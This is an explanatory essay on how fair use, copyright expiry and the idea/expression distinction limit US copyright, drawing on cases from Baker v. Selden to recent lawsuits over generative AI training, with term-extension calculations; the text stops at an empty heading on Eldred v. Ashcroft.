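# How fair use, expiry and the idea/expression distinction limit copyright, and how AI training tests them

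## What does copyright control, and what would it forbid without limits?

Copyright gives creators the legal right to control the copying of their works for a limited time. It covers books, songs, photographs, films, software and most other things people write, draw or record. The owner can sell the copyright, license it or leave it to heirs.

Copyright law also limits the owner's rights. Nobody owns ideas or facts, protection expires after a number of years, and some copying is fair even without permission. Lawyers often call these rules safety valves, because they release a use or a work from the owner's control. The rules developed around books, sheet music and, later, photocopiers and video recorders. Companies that build generative AI models, which produce text, images or music on request, now copy millions of protected works, and US courts are hearing dozens of lawsuits over whether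 the rules excuse this copying.

### The owner's rights and the test for infringement

The U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, to prepare derivative works based on it (such as a translation, a sequel or a film version), to distribute copies to the public, and, for most kinds of work, to perform or display it publicly. A sixth right, over digital audio transmission, applies only to sound recordings. Photocopying a chapter is reproduction, and reading a poem aloud to an audience is performance, but nobody needs a licence to read a book silently, remember it or learn from it. The distinction is harder to apply on a computer, which has to copy a file to do anything with it.

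Copyright protection begins automatically when an author fixes an original work in a lasting form, such as ink on paper or a file on a disk. A work is original if the author created it rather than copying it and used at least a small amount of creativity. Registration is optional, but the owner of an American work must register it before suing in the United States.

To win a suit, the owner must first prove that the defendant copied. Defendants rarely admit this, so owners usually rely on circumstantial evidence that the defendant had access to the work (a reasonable chance to see or hear it) and that the two works are similar in ways coincidence is unlikely to explain. The owner must then prove substantial similarity, meaning that the defendant took enough protected expression to infringe. Neither step requires proof of intent, so a person who copies in good faith still infringes.

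A copyright owner has to prove copying, so a person who independently creates the same work does not infringe. A patent, by contrast, binds even an inventor who never heard of the earlier invention. In 1936 the American judge Learned Hand imagined someone who had never read Keats but composed the "Ode on a Grecian Urn" independently. Hand reasoned that this person would be an author with their own copyright. Others could not copy the new poem, though they could freely copy Keats's identical one.

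This rule is hard to apply to music. In 1976 a judge found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", a hit for the Chiffons, because Harrison had copied it subconsciously. In *AI, Originality, and Creativity* (2024), the lawyer and musician Damien Riehl contends that the ruling ended independent creation for songwriters, who must now prove that they never heard a tune in a grocery store or a friend's car. That overstates the ruling's effect, because the owner must still prove copying. Riehl also says Harrison denied having heard the song, but Nova Southeastern University's *A Musician and Attorney Says He Has Computer Generated Every Possible Melody* points out that Harrison admitted hearing it. Riehl's practical complaint has some merit, though. Access is easy to allege now that streaming services offer nearly every song to everyone. Riehl estimates that fighting such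 a dispute to the end can take as much as about $2 million in legal fees, and many songwriters would rather share a credit.

### What the right is for

The US Constitution empowers Congress "To promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts" by giving authors and inventors exclusive rights "for limited Times". This wording suggests that copyright rewards authors in order to supply the public with knowledge and art. The clause never uses the word "copyright", as Dallon notes in *The Problem with Congress and Copyright Law*.

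The economic problem behind the clause is that works cost a lot to make and very little to copy. Suppose a biography costs $60,000 in time and research to write and $3 a copy to print. If any printer may sell it, competition drives the price towards $3 and the biographer recovers nothing. If the biographer controls copying, the price can rise to, say, $15, and 5,000 sales cover both the writing and the printing. The Supreme Court had this mechanism in mind in 1985 when it called copyright "the engine of free expression", in a passage that the law blog Copyhype quotes.

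The arrangement also has drawbacks for readers and later authors. In the same example, a reader who would pay $8 goes without the book, although an extra copy would cost only $3. Nearly every new work borrows something from older ones, and each borrowing that needs a licence makes the new work more expensive to write.

Copyright also conflicts with free speech. In *Rehabilitating the Property Theory of Copyright's First Amendment Exemption*, Chiang repeats an example from the legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld. A statute that banned reciting a certain poem in public would plainly violate the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech, yet a copyright owner may sue over the same recital.

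### The three safety valves

Under the idea/expression distinction, copyright covers only the way an author expresses something. Anyone may use the underlying idea, fact, method or system. For example, a historian's copyright in a book about the French Revolution covers the book's sentences but not the facts about the Revolution.

Copyright ends entirely when its term expires. For works by individual authors, the US term is now the author's life plus seventy years. The work then enters the public domain, the stock of material that copyright does not protect, and anyone may print, perform or rewrite it.

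Fair use excuses some copying of protected expression while copyright lasts. It is a defence in US law, and courts decide it case by case by weighing four statutory factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. Quotation in a review is the standard example.

The label for these rules comes from the free speech debate. Heins (2003), in *The progress of science and useful arts*, a report for the Free Expression Policy Project, wrote of four "free-expression safety valves". Vogele (2004), in *Safety valves*, lists them: the idea/expression distinction, fair use, the public domain and the first-sale rule, which lets the owner of a lawful copy resell it. The first-sale rule covers only the physical copy, so it does little for a person who wants to quote or adapt the text.

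*First Amendment Constraints on Copyright after Golan v. Holder* (Netanel, 2013) traces the view that copyright's own limits reconcile it with free speech to a 1970 article by the law professor Melville Nimmer. Nimmer relied chiefly on the rule that ideas stay free, but he also credited the limited term and merger, the rule that expression is unprotected when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways. He added fair use later. The Supreme Court adopted much of this in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003) and *Golan v. Holder* (2012), where it called the idea/expression distinction and fair use copyright's "built-in First Amendment accommodations". The Court did not include expiry, and in both cases it upheld statutes that shrank the public domain. Congress can therefore weaken expiry more easily than the other two limits.

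### With the valves shut

If fair use alone were removed, a critic would need permission to print a paragraph of a novel or read it out on the radio. The first reproduces the work and the second performs it. Permission would have to come from the person being criticised, who could refuse at any price or license only admirers. Quoting a few words might still be lawful, because so little copying may fall short of substantial similarity. A parody that closely followed its target would need permission, and so would a scholar's long extract.

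If fair use were restored but the idea/expression distinction removed, copyright would also cover ideas and facts. Edgar Allan Poe published "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", usually considered the first modern detective story, in 1841, and died in 1849. Under today's term, his heirs would have controlled the idea of a brilliant amateur who solves a baffling crime until the end of 1919. Arthur Conan Doyle would have needed their consent to introduce Sherlock Holmes in 1887. The first newspaper to report an election result could stop others from reporting it.

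If only expiry were removed, the harm would build up more slowly. A choir would have to find whoever owns a song from 1700 before singing it. If the composer and each descendant had two children, there would be about two thousand heirs after eleven generations. Any of them might own a share, unless an ancestor had sold the copyright to a publisher.

Thomas Babington Macaulay, the historian and politician, made the classic case against very long copyright terms in the British Parliament on 5 February 1841, as recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*. Thomas Noon Talfourd had proposed that copyright should last for sixty years after the author's death. The law then gave authors twenty-eight years or their lifetime, whichever was longer. Macaulay called copyright "a tax on readers for the purpose of giving a bounty to writers", but accepted it as a less bad way to pay them than patronage. He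 argued that the harm of a monopoly grows with every year it lasts, while the encouragement to the author hardly grows, since few people exert themselves for money that strangers will collect half a century after their death. His example was Samuel Johnson, who had been dead for fifty-six years. Macaulay guessed that Johnson would have preferred twopence for a plate of beef to the prospect of such a long copyright. Yet under the bill some bookseller would probably still own Johnson's short novel *Rasselas*, and might charge five shillings for what Macaulay could buy for sixpence.

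A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a book earns the same sum every year, its author lives for thirty years after publishing it, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Extending the posthumous term from twenty years to sixty lengthens the monopoly by 80 per cent but raises the copyright's value on the day of publication by about 8 per cent. Most books stop selling long before the extra years begin, so the typical author would gain even less.

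The money would not reliably reach the family either. Talfourd's side liked to cite Milton's granddaughter, who lived in poverty until a charity performance in 1750. Macaulay replied that at that time a bookseller, Tonson, claimed a perpetual right in *Paradise Lost*, and within about two years had obtained an injunction against a cheap edition. Heirs who did keep a copyright might use it to keep a famous book out of print. Samuel Richardson's grandson, a clergyman, thought novel-reading sinful, and James Boswell's eldest son was ashamed of the *Life of Johnson*. The bill let others reprint a work after five years' neglect and a year's notice, but Macaulay saw that an owner could defeat this with a token edition of twelve copies at thirty guineas each. He also predicted that readers who saw nothing wrong in pirating dead authors' books would soon stop respecting the rights of living authors.

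Talfourd replied that the fear of suppression was an equally strong objection to a twenty-eight-year term, and that books had become cheaper since Parliament lengthened the term in 1814. The first reply is correct, though Macaulay had already conceded that the question was a matter of degree. The second is weak, because steam presses and machine-made paper were spreading in the same years and could also have lowered prices. The House rejected the bill by 45 votes to 38. Parliament passed a compromise a year later. Primary Sources on Copyright's *Copyright Amendment Act, 1842* gives the new term as the author's life plus seven years, or forty-two years from publication, whichever was longer.

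While Macaulay worried about readers, Robinson worried about artists in the 1982 science fiction story *Melancholy Elephants*. A composer's widow tries to persuade a senator to kill a bill that would make copyright perpetual. She argues that the human ear can distinguish only so many melodies, that artists therefore discover tunes rather than create them, and that a society that keeps every tune under copyright forever will run out of new ones. Her world has sixteen billion people, more than half of them registered as artists, and a computer search at the Copyright Office rejects two of every five musical submissions. Her husband wrote her a song for their fortieth anniversary, learned that it matched a popular tune from his childhood, and killed himself.

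Perpetual copyright alone would not produce this world. In the story, writers have also won lawsuits over bare ideas, so the idea/expression distinction is gone too. Robinson also drops independent creation, since the computer rejects any match, even an accidental one. The real Copyright Office runs no such search, and two composers who separately write the same tune can each own their version. The story's arithmetic still holds despite these differences, and two programmers later carried it out.

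### Every melody on a hard drive

In 2019 Riehl and a colleague, Noah Rubin, began the All the Music project. They had a program write out every twelve-note melody that can be made from the eight notes of a major scale, from one *do* to the next. There are 8 to the power of 12, or 68,719,476,736, such melodies. At Riehl's figure of 300,000 a second, generating them takes about 64 hours. Larger sets, with more notes and some rhythm, have since brought the total to 471 billion.

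The two men then gave up any rights they might have in the files, hoping to shield songwriters from lawsuits like Harrison's. All the Music's *FAQs* argue that songwriters benefit whether or not copyright covers machine-made melodies. If it does, the project owned the melodies and has released them. If it does not, because melodies are only numbers and numbers are facts, then nobody can own them.

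They don't, because copyright depends on where a work came from, as in Hand's example about Keats. A defendant who copied an owned work can't rely on an identical free copy somewhere else. Andres Guadamuz, in TechnoLlama's *Can someone copyright every possible melody*, quotes the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson making this point within days of the project's publicity in 2020. To use the database as a defence, a songwriter would have to show that the tune came from it, and hardly anyone composes by searching through 68 billion files. The second branch of the fork also has a gap, because US law's denial of copyright to a program's output when no human authored it is no reason to deny copyright to a person who writes the same notes. Huber (2026), in *Falling Flat*, likewise concludes that such projects neither free existing melodies nor meaningfully reduce the risk of litigation.

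The catalogue is also incomplete. It originally covered a range of one octave, and Nova Southeastern University cites Elton John's "Goodbye Yellow Brick Road" as a hit with leaps wider than that. This objection is less serious, because running the program for longer would fix it.

The project does show that short melodies are scarce enough for people to write the same one by accident. A five-note phrase using three pitches has only 243 possible arrangements. Even the total of 68 billion overstates the supply, because many of the sequences sound awful, as Riehl concedes, and songwriters favour the pleasant ones. Courts therefore have good reason to demand more than a shared run of common notes. In a suit over Katy Perry's "Dark Horse", a jury awarded $2.8 million for a short repeated pattern that appears 8,128 times in the project's first dataset. The judge overturned the verdict in March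 2020, reasoning that the pattern consisted of musical building blocks open to everyone, and an appeals court agreed. Riehl had publicised the argument shortly before the ruling, but acknowledges that no court cited him.

### How developers build a generative model, and where copies arise

Riehl and Rubin's program generated melodies by counting through combinations of notes, without copying any songs. Under the independent creation rule, its files therefore don't infringe copyright, even where they match a hit song. Developers of generative models, by contrast, train them on existing works.

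AI developers first acquire works by downloading web pages, e-books, pictures and recordings, or by buying printed books and scanning them. Every download or scan reproduces a whole work. The source of the copy can also matter. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a suit by authors against the company that makes the Claude models, Judge William Alsup separated training from keeping pirated books, a distinction that appears in the headline of Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month, Judge Vince Chhabria did not treat the unlawful source as decisive, as *Training on Trial* (2026) observes.

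Engineers then clean the text by removing menus, formatting, duplicates and poor material. They cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the computer handles as numbers. Each step can save a new copy to disk, and a company may keep the originals for later models. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) warns that the 2025 rulings do not broadly shield companies from liability for acquiring or keeping works unlawfully, whatever courts decide about training.

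Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters so that it predicts its data better. For a language model, the program loads a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually follows, so a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The program then shifts each parameter slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Image and music models are often trained on a different task, such as restoring a picture after the program has added noise, but the program adjusts their parameters in much the same way. Training makes further copies of the works, most of them short-lived, as the works pass through the computers' memory.

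Training leaves a file of weights, the model's parameters, which often number in the many billions. The file contains no readable pages from any book. Copyright owners nevertheless allege that the weights are a copy when a model can reproduce passages of its training data, and developers reply that the weights hold only statistical patterns. If the owners are right, a company that publishes its weights is also distributing copies.

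The output may also contain a copy. A model generates its answer to a user's request token by token, and the answer usually matches no single source. When it closely resembles a protected work, the owner can allege another copy, and the ordinary infringement test applies. Proving access may then be easier than it was in the case over "He's So Fine", because the developer's records can show whether the work was in the training data.

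## Why are ideas, facts and methods free to copy?

To decide whether a work, including a model's output, infringes an earlier one, a court must first set aside the ideas, facts and methods the two share. US courts have been working out how to do this since a nineteenth-century dispute about account books.

### From account books to a treaty

Charles Selden, chief accountant to the treasurer of Hamilton County, Ohio, devised a bookkeeping system that showed a whole period's accounts on one page or two facing pages. In 1859 he took steps to copyright a book that explained the system and included blank forms. W. C. M. Baker later sold forms that did much the same job, with the columns rearranged and different headings. Selden had died by then, and his widow sued Baker.

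In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Selden's widow. Justice Joseph Bradley reasoned that the copyright covered Selden's explanation of his bookkeeping system but left the system open to everyone. People could not keep accounts in Selden's way without suitably ruled pages, so Baker could sell them the pages. Bradley compared the book to a treatise on medicines, whose author gets no exclusive right to make the medicines. An inventor who wants to control a method must apply for a patent, and an official then checks that the method is new, which nobody does for a copyright. Bradley wrote that letting an author own a method merely by describing it in print would be "a surprise and a fraud upon the public". *Commentary on Baker v. Selden* (Bracha, 2008) also stresses this division between patent and copyright, under which only a patent can protect a functional method.

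Congress wrote the rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act of 1976, under which copyright never extends to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the author describes or illustrates it. Article 9(2) of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, requires members to protect expressions, but not ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such. TRIPS therefore binds most countries to the distinction, though neither it nor the US act defines an idea.

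### Learned Hand's series of abstractions

The best-known attempt to explain where ideas end and expression begins came from a lawsuit over two comedies. Anne Nichols wrote *Abie's Irish Rose*, a hugely successful play in which a Jewish man secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman and both fathers are outraged. She sued Universal after it made *The Cohens and the Kellys*, a film about feuding Jewish and Irish neighbours whose children secretly marry.

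In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation*, Hand (1930) wrote that copyright must cover more than the literal text, or a plagiarist would escape by changing a few words. But a reader can describe any play in increasingly general terms by leaving out more of the incident, until perhaps only the title remains. Protection ends somewhere in this series of abstractions, because otherwise the playwright would own the play's ideas too.

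*Romeo and Juliet* makes a convenient example, if we imagine that Shakespeare wrote it last year.

| Level | What a later writer takes | Does copyright cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | Shakespeare's lines | Yes |
| Close paraphrase | Every scene and speech, put into modern English | Yes |
| Detailed plot | The masked ball, the balcony, the friar's secret wedding, the friend's death, the revenge killing, the exile, the sleeping potion, the letter that never arrives and the two suicides | Probably |
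| Outline | Children of feuding families marry in secret, a killing separates them and a misunderstanding ends in death | Probably not |
| Premise | Lovers from hostile families | No |
| Theme | Love against inherited hatred | No |

*West Side Story* falls between the detailed plot and the outline. It keeps the dance, the balcony (now a fire escape), the friend's death, the revenge killing and the message that goes wrong, but it has no sleeping potion and its heroine survives. Nothing in either work marks the point where a plot becomes general enough to copy freely, and Hand wrote that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." If Shakespeare's play had been under copyright, the musical's producers would have been wise to buy a licence, though a defence lawyer could fairly have called what they took an outline.

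He found Nichols's case easy, though. The two works shared a quarrel between fathers, a marriage, grandchildren and a reconciliation. In her play the fathers quarrelled over religion, and their grandchildren brought them together. Religion played no part in the film, where the fathers made peace after one of them honestly gave up a fortune. Hand applied the same distinction to characters. A writer who closely imitated Malvolio from *Twelfth Night* might infringe, but any writer could create a vain steward who falls in love with his mistress. Hand wrote that Nichols's young lovers were little more than "loving and fertile".

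In *Silent Similarity*, Litman (2015) argues that lawyers have largely forgotten the problem behind *Nichols* and similar cases, which was how a work made of pictures could infringe one made of words. A silent film could borrow hardly any dialogue, so the dispute had to be about plot and character.

Six years later, a film company lost in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation* (Hand, 1936). Its film and the plaintiffs' play both drew on a real murder trial, which anyone could dramatise, but the film also followed the play's invented incidents too closely. The company pointed to older works that used the same devices. Hand replied that a copyrighted work has to be original but, unlike a patented invention, doesn't have to be new.

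### Merger, stock scenes and facts

Merger applies when there is almost no choice of words for expressing an idea. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), Procter & Gamble had copied, nearly word for word, a rule telling people how to enter a sweepstake with their name, address and social security number. A federal appeals court found no infringement because the rule could be stated in only a few ways, and someone who owned them all would in effect own the contest. Litigants have also argued that merger applies to Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court opinions.

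Where an idea allows a few more choices, courts often protect the expression only against nearly identical copying, which lawyers call thin protection.

Stock elements are free to copy for a related reason. Courts call them *scènes à faire* (French for "scenes that must be done"). The writer of a realistic police drama could leave out the drunks and derelict cars, but audiences expect them. In 1986 an appeals court said both would appear in any realistic story about policing the South Bronx, and rejected a claim against the film *Fort Apache, the Bronx*. Hand had said something similar about Nichols's comic fathers, because he doubted she had invented them.

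Facts are free to copy because nobody creates them. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), Rural, a Kansas telephone company, refused to license its listings to Feist, which published directories covering a wider area. Feist copied 1,309 of the listings anyway, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copyists. The Supreme Court ruled for Feist because Rural's alphabetical list of names, towns and numbers lacked even the small amount of creativity that copyright requires. The Court also rejected the older theory that hard work alone could earn a copyright. A compiler can own a creative selection or arrangement of facts, such as a guide to the hundred best restaurants in Kansas, but anyone may still copy the addresses.

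*Feist* was an easy case for this rule, because state regulation already required Rural to publish a directory. A company has a stronger case for protection if it spends millions collecting data it isn't required to publish. In 1996 the European Union gave database makers who invest substantially a fifteen-year right separate from copyright. US law has no general equivalent, so American compilers rely mainly on contracts and on restricting access.

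Facts remain free to copy even when they are part of a good story. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* describes a suit over "Top Guns", a 1983 magazine article about the US Navy's school for fighter pilots. The plaintiff argued that Paramount's 2022 film *Top Gun: Maverick* infringed the article's copyright, and the trial judge granted Paramount summary judgment.

### Taking a program apart

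Software is harder to deal with because a program is a text written to make a machine do something, so it contains methods throughout. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the federal appeals court in New York turned Hand's series of abstractions into a procedure.

Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on mainframe computers. One component, called Adapter, translated the program's requests so that the program could run on different operating systems. Altai hired a programmer from Computer Associates, who used code copied from Adapter for about 30 per cent of a rival component. Altai's managers learned of the copying when Computer Associates sued, and they had other programmers, who had never seen Adapter, rewrite the copied parts. Altai paid damages for the first version, and the appeal concerned the rewritten version.

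The court's method has three steps. In the abstraction step, the judge describes the program at each level, from the individual instructions through the modules they form to the program's overall purpose. In the filtration step, the judge removes whatever copyright does not protect at each level, including structures needed for efficiency (another case of merger), features needed for the hardware or for compatibility with other programs (the software version of stock scenes), and material in the public domain. In the comparison step, the judge decides whether the defendant copied a substantial part of what is left.

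Once the court had filtered Adapter in this way, little remained that Altai's rewritten version shared, so Altai won on that version. The operating systems dictated Adapter's list of services, for instance. A programmer can therefore study what a rival's program does and write new code to do the same. Another advantage of the method is that a judge has to state what was filtered out and why, which an appeals court can then check.

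### Style, and the pressure on it

A style is a way of making works, so it resembles a method more than a finished text. In *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, Landes and Posner (1989) say that techniques such as the sonnet, perspective in painting and stream-of-consciousness writing fall between idea and expression, but that the law treats them as ideas. They think this does little harm to the inventor of a technique, because imitators need time and skill to use it well. That assumption was reasonable in 1989, but generative models have weakened it by making imitation quick and cheap.

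Style can still help show infringement. In 1987 a New York judge ruled that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover, which shows the world shrinking beyond Manhattan. The judge treated the sketchy style as one part of the cover's expression, but also found that the poster had copied particular buildings, details and lettering. An illustrator or image model that copied only Steinberg's thin lines and childlike perspective would be much less likely to infringe.

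The similarity test used by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Hollywood, makes this less certain. It has two parts, and a plaintiff must pass both. The extrinsic test compares the works' protected elements objectively, with the help of experts. In the intrinsic test, jurors decide without experts whether an ordinary person would find the works similar in "total concept and feel". That phrase comes from a 1970 case about greeting cards, where it made sense because the defendant had copied an original combination of words, drawings and layout, even though the words alone were too common to protect. Later rulings moved the analysis of such combinations into the extrinsic test, so jurors now decide the intrinsic test on little more than an impression.

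"Concept" is a strange word for the test because section 102(b) expressly excludes concepts from copyright. A work's feel can also come from elements nobody owns. In *Williams v. Gaye*, Marvin Gaye's family claimed that "Blurred Lines", Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's 2013 hit, infringed Gaye's 1977 song "Got to Give It Up". A jury agreed, and the final award was about $5.3 million. The Ninth Circuit upheld the finding against Thicke and Williams in 2018. It held that music deserves broad protection because composers have many choices, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Williams v. Gaye* (2018). Judge Jacquelyn Nguyen dissented. She found that the songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm, and warned that the Gayes had managed to "copyright a musical style".

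Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says It's Okay To Copyright An Entire Style Of Music* overstates the ruling. The majority held only that some evidence supported the verdict, such as similar hooks and bass lines, and that it could not retry the case. Haynes Boone's *The Blurred Line Between Inspiration and Infringement* more fairly criticizes the opinion for giving musicians almost no guidance on where inspiration becomes infringement. Courts have since been firmer about leaving common musical material free to copy, as in the "Dark Horse" ruling. In 2024, an appeals court in New York held that Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" did not infringe "Let's Get It On" by sharing a chord progression and its rhythm.

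Relying on a jury's impression of similarity can also hurt copyright owners. In *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik sued the tattoo artist Kat Von D over a tattoo of his portrait of Miles Davis. Sedlik could not own Davis's face, but he had arranged the fingers, hair and lighting. Von D traced the photograph, and her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference". The jury still found the two not substantially similar. Three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the verdict in January 2026 because precedent barred them from second-guessing the jury's impression, although two of them thought the tattoo infringed and wanted to abolish the intrinsic test, which relies on that impression. Sedlik had strong evidence of copied detail, but on appeal he also had to argue that the works shared a mood of melancholy.

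Law360's *9th Circ. Grants Rare Rehearing In Kat Von D Tattoo Fight* reports that in June the court vacated the ruling and agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel. The panel heard argument in late September and has not yet ruled. Dropping the intrinsic test would make it harder for a jury to side with a plaintiff because two works share a style, or with a copyist because they vaguely seem different.

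### Why leave ideas free?

One reason is free speech. A critic of a political manifesto has to be able to repeat its claims to answer them, and the rule allows this without a judge having to decide whether the speech is valuable. The rule works less well when the expression itself is the news. Nimmer, who did the most to develop the free speech argument, saw this problem with photographs of the My Lai massacre, because words could not give the public what the pictures did.

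Ideas are also free to copy because authors build on each other's work. Shakespeare took the story of *Romeo and Juliet* largely from a poem by Arthur Brooke, who died in 1563. He borrowed so much of the detailed plot that the idea/expression distinction might not have protected him. Under today's term, the poem would have stayed in copyright until the end of 1633, seventeen years after Shakespeare's death, so he might have needed permission from Brooke's heirs. Writers don't need permission to borrow only the premise of lovers from feuding families, and hundreds have borrowed it.

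Landes, an economist, and Posner, a judge, turned this into an argument about the "cost of expression", their term for the cost of creating a work before any copies are printed. Suppose a hundred novelists each want to write about lovers from feuding families. Each book costs $40,000 to write, and expected earnings after printing costs are spread evenly between $40,000 and $60,000, so all hundred are worth writing. Now suppose the first author owned the idea, and each of the others had to spend $8,000 to find, negotiate with and pay that author. About forty of them would expect a loss and give up.

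A clever owner would charge poorer novelists less. Landes and Posner accept that bargaining would probably prevent the extreme case, in which only one novel survives. But bargaining costs money too, and an owner can't easily tell which novelists are poor. The owner's licence income would do little to encourage new premises, because thinking of one takes almost no work compared with writing the book. Most authors, not knowing whether they would be the first or the fortieth to use an idea, would therefore prefer a rule that left ideas free.

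Owning ideas would also encourage people to stockpile them and wait for others to write books that use them. Riehl and Rubin's 68 billion melodies show how easily a program could build such a stockpile. Judges would have to define each idea and then find it in a later work that expressed it quite differently.

The argument is weaker for ideas that take years to develop. Landes and Posner's example is the Coase theorem, an economic result about how people bargain over legal rights. They concede that it took long training and thought, but argue that a famous theorist earns money and prestige anyway, and that two scholars often reach a result at about the same time. Selden had no professor's salary, but he had other ways to earn from his system. Samuelson (2004), in *Baker v. Selden*, describes a lucrative contract that Selden signed with Hamilton County in 1865 for its use. The contract shows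 that he could sell his system without owning every form that used it, though it doesn't prove that inventors of methods are always paid enough.

### Is the distinction only a label?

Critics say judges first decide on other grounds whether a defendant took too much, and then call what was taken "expression" or "idea" to match. The table above shows how this could happen. A judge who disliked *West Side Story* could list its shared incidents, while one who admired it could describe it as another story about lovers from hostile families. Hand lent the critics support in 1960 when he wrote that decisions about the boundary must inevitably be "ad hoc".

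Marquette University Law School's *Learned Hand* (2018) contends that sceptics misread such remarks. *Nichols* supports this reading. After saying that nobody could fix the boundary, Hand compared the plots and characters in detail to explain his decision. He conceded that any line would seem arbitrary, but wrote that this "is no excuse for not drawing it". Many cases are also clear. A novelist may invent a British secret agent who enjoys good living, but may not reprint a chapter about James Bond. People seldom sue over clear cases, so court reports make the line look more uncertain than it is for most writers.

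The critics are right that the words "idea" and "expression" do little to decide the cases in the middle. Landes and Posner said the same about the computer desktops of the 1980s, and proposed comparing what later firms would lose if one company owned the design with what the designer would lose if rivals could copy it. The same comparison helps with plots. A playwright who has to avoid Shakespeare's friar, potion and undelivered letter can invent other incidents with modest effort, but one who has to avoid every pair of lovers from hostile families loses a whole kind of story. This gives a judge a reason to protect the detailed plot and leave the premise free to copy, though a songwriter still can't use it to predict how a jury will judge a bass line.

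## What does the expiry of copyright achieve, and how long must protection last?

Copyright does not protect ideas, so any composer may mix jazz with the classical concerto. But an orchestra that wants to play George Gershwin's *Rhapsody in Blue*, from 1924, needs his actual notes, which were under copyright in the United States until the end of 2019. United Airlines had to pay $500,000 to use the piece. Justice Stephen Breyer (2003) cited that figure in a dissent about how far Congress may extend copyright.

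Once copyright expires, anyone may copy the notes too. Expiry is also easier to apply than the idea/expression distinction, because it usually depends on dates rather than on a jury's judgment of how much copying is too much.

### From fourteen years to ninety-five

Britain's Statute of Anne, in force from 1710, gave the author of a new book fourteen years of protection from publication, and another fourteen if the author was still alive when the first term ended. Books already in print got a single term of twenty-one years. London's booksellers kept claiming a perpetual right under judge-made law until the House of Lords rejected the claim in 1774. The first US Congress adopted the same two fourteen-year terms in 1790, and later Congresses lengthened protection four times.

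| US act | Longest term for a published work | Share of a perpetual copyright's value, at 7% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 14 + 14 = 28 years | 85.0% |
| 1831 | 28 + 14 = 42 years | 94.2% |
| 1909 | 28 + 28 = 56 years | 97.7% |
| 1976 | Author's life + 50 years, or 75 years from publication | 99.4% (for 75 years) |
| 1998 | Author's life + 70 years, or 95 years from publication | 99.8% (for 95 years) |

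The fixed term in the last two rows applies to works published before 1978 and to works made for hire, which are mostly works that employees create for an employer, such as Hollywood films.

The first three rows overstate how long most works stayed protected, because owners had to apply for the second term and few did. Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues (2002), in *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998*, cite a study in which owners renewed fewer than 15 per cent of copyrights. The rest of the works entered the public domain after twenty-eight years. The 1976 act dropped renewal for new works, so a forgotten pamphlet now stays protected as long as a popular novel. For obscure works, this change mattered much more than the twenty years Congress added in 1998.

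The 1998 extension, however, immediately affected older works. *Eldred Golan and their Aftermath* (2024) explains that the extension stopped protected works from entering the public domain for twenty years, though it removed none that were already there. Books and films from 1923 entered only in January 2019. Another year's works have followed every January since, and those published in 1930 entered at the start of 2026.

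### What the extra years are worth to an author

The percentages in the table come from a standard calculation. Money that arrives later is worth less today, because a smaller sum could earn interest in the meantime. At an interest rate *r*, a dollar due in *t* years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* now. If a book earns one dollar a year for ever, all those payments together are worth 1/*r* today, or $14.29 at 7 per cent. A copyright that lasts *T* years captures this share of the total:

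1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*

If a work earns $1 a year and future income is discounted at 7 per cent a year, twenty-eight years of copyright are worth $12.14 today, or 85.0 per cent of the value of a copyright that never expires. Adding sixty-seven years, to reach today's term of ninety-five, adds only $2.13.

Akerlof and sixteen other economists, five of them Nobel laureates, applied this method to the 1998 act in a brief to the Supreme Court. They imagined an author who lives for thirty years after writing a book, so that the act lengthens the copyright from eighty years to a hundred. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, the extra twenty years raise the value of the author's royalties by 0.33 per cent, or $165 on royalties originally worth $50,000. The gain is 1.28 per cent at an interest rate of 5 per cent, and 0.04 per cent at 10 per cent.

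The economists thought that extending copyright gave practically no incentive for works that already existed in 1998, since their authors had already written them. These works also accounted for most of the cost, because a reader who can't afford an old book loses out now, while extending a new book's copyright has no such effect for eighty years. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, a loss today counts 224 times as much as the same loss in eighty years.

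The calculation assumes that a book earns the same amount every year, which hardly any book does. Breyer used a congressional estimate that 3.8 per cent of books with renewed copyrights go out of print each year. If expected income shrinks at that rate, the formula becomes 1 − ((1 − 0.038)/(1 + *r*))^*T*. Twenty-eight years then capture 94.9 per cent of a perpetual right's value, and ninety-five years 99.996 per cent. Assuming constant income therefore makes long terms look more useful to the typical author than they are.

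Classics may not earn a steady income either, because their sales can rise long after publication. *Moby-Dick* sold badly during Herman Melville's lifetime and became famous about thirty years after his death. The last twenty years of copyright in such a book could be very valuable to the owner, but no author can count on this when deciding whether to write.

The interest rate matters more than either of these points. At 3 per cent, a term of twenty-eight years captures 56 per cent of the value, seventy-five years 89 per cent and ninety-five years 94 per cent. Akerlof and colleagues defend a rate of 7 per cent by arguing that royalties are risky and that investors demand a higher return on risky income. That seems right for a new novel, but less so for a large studio that spreads its risk over hundreds of films.

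### *Eldred v. Ashcroft*

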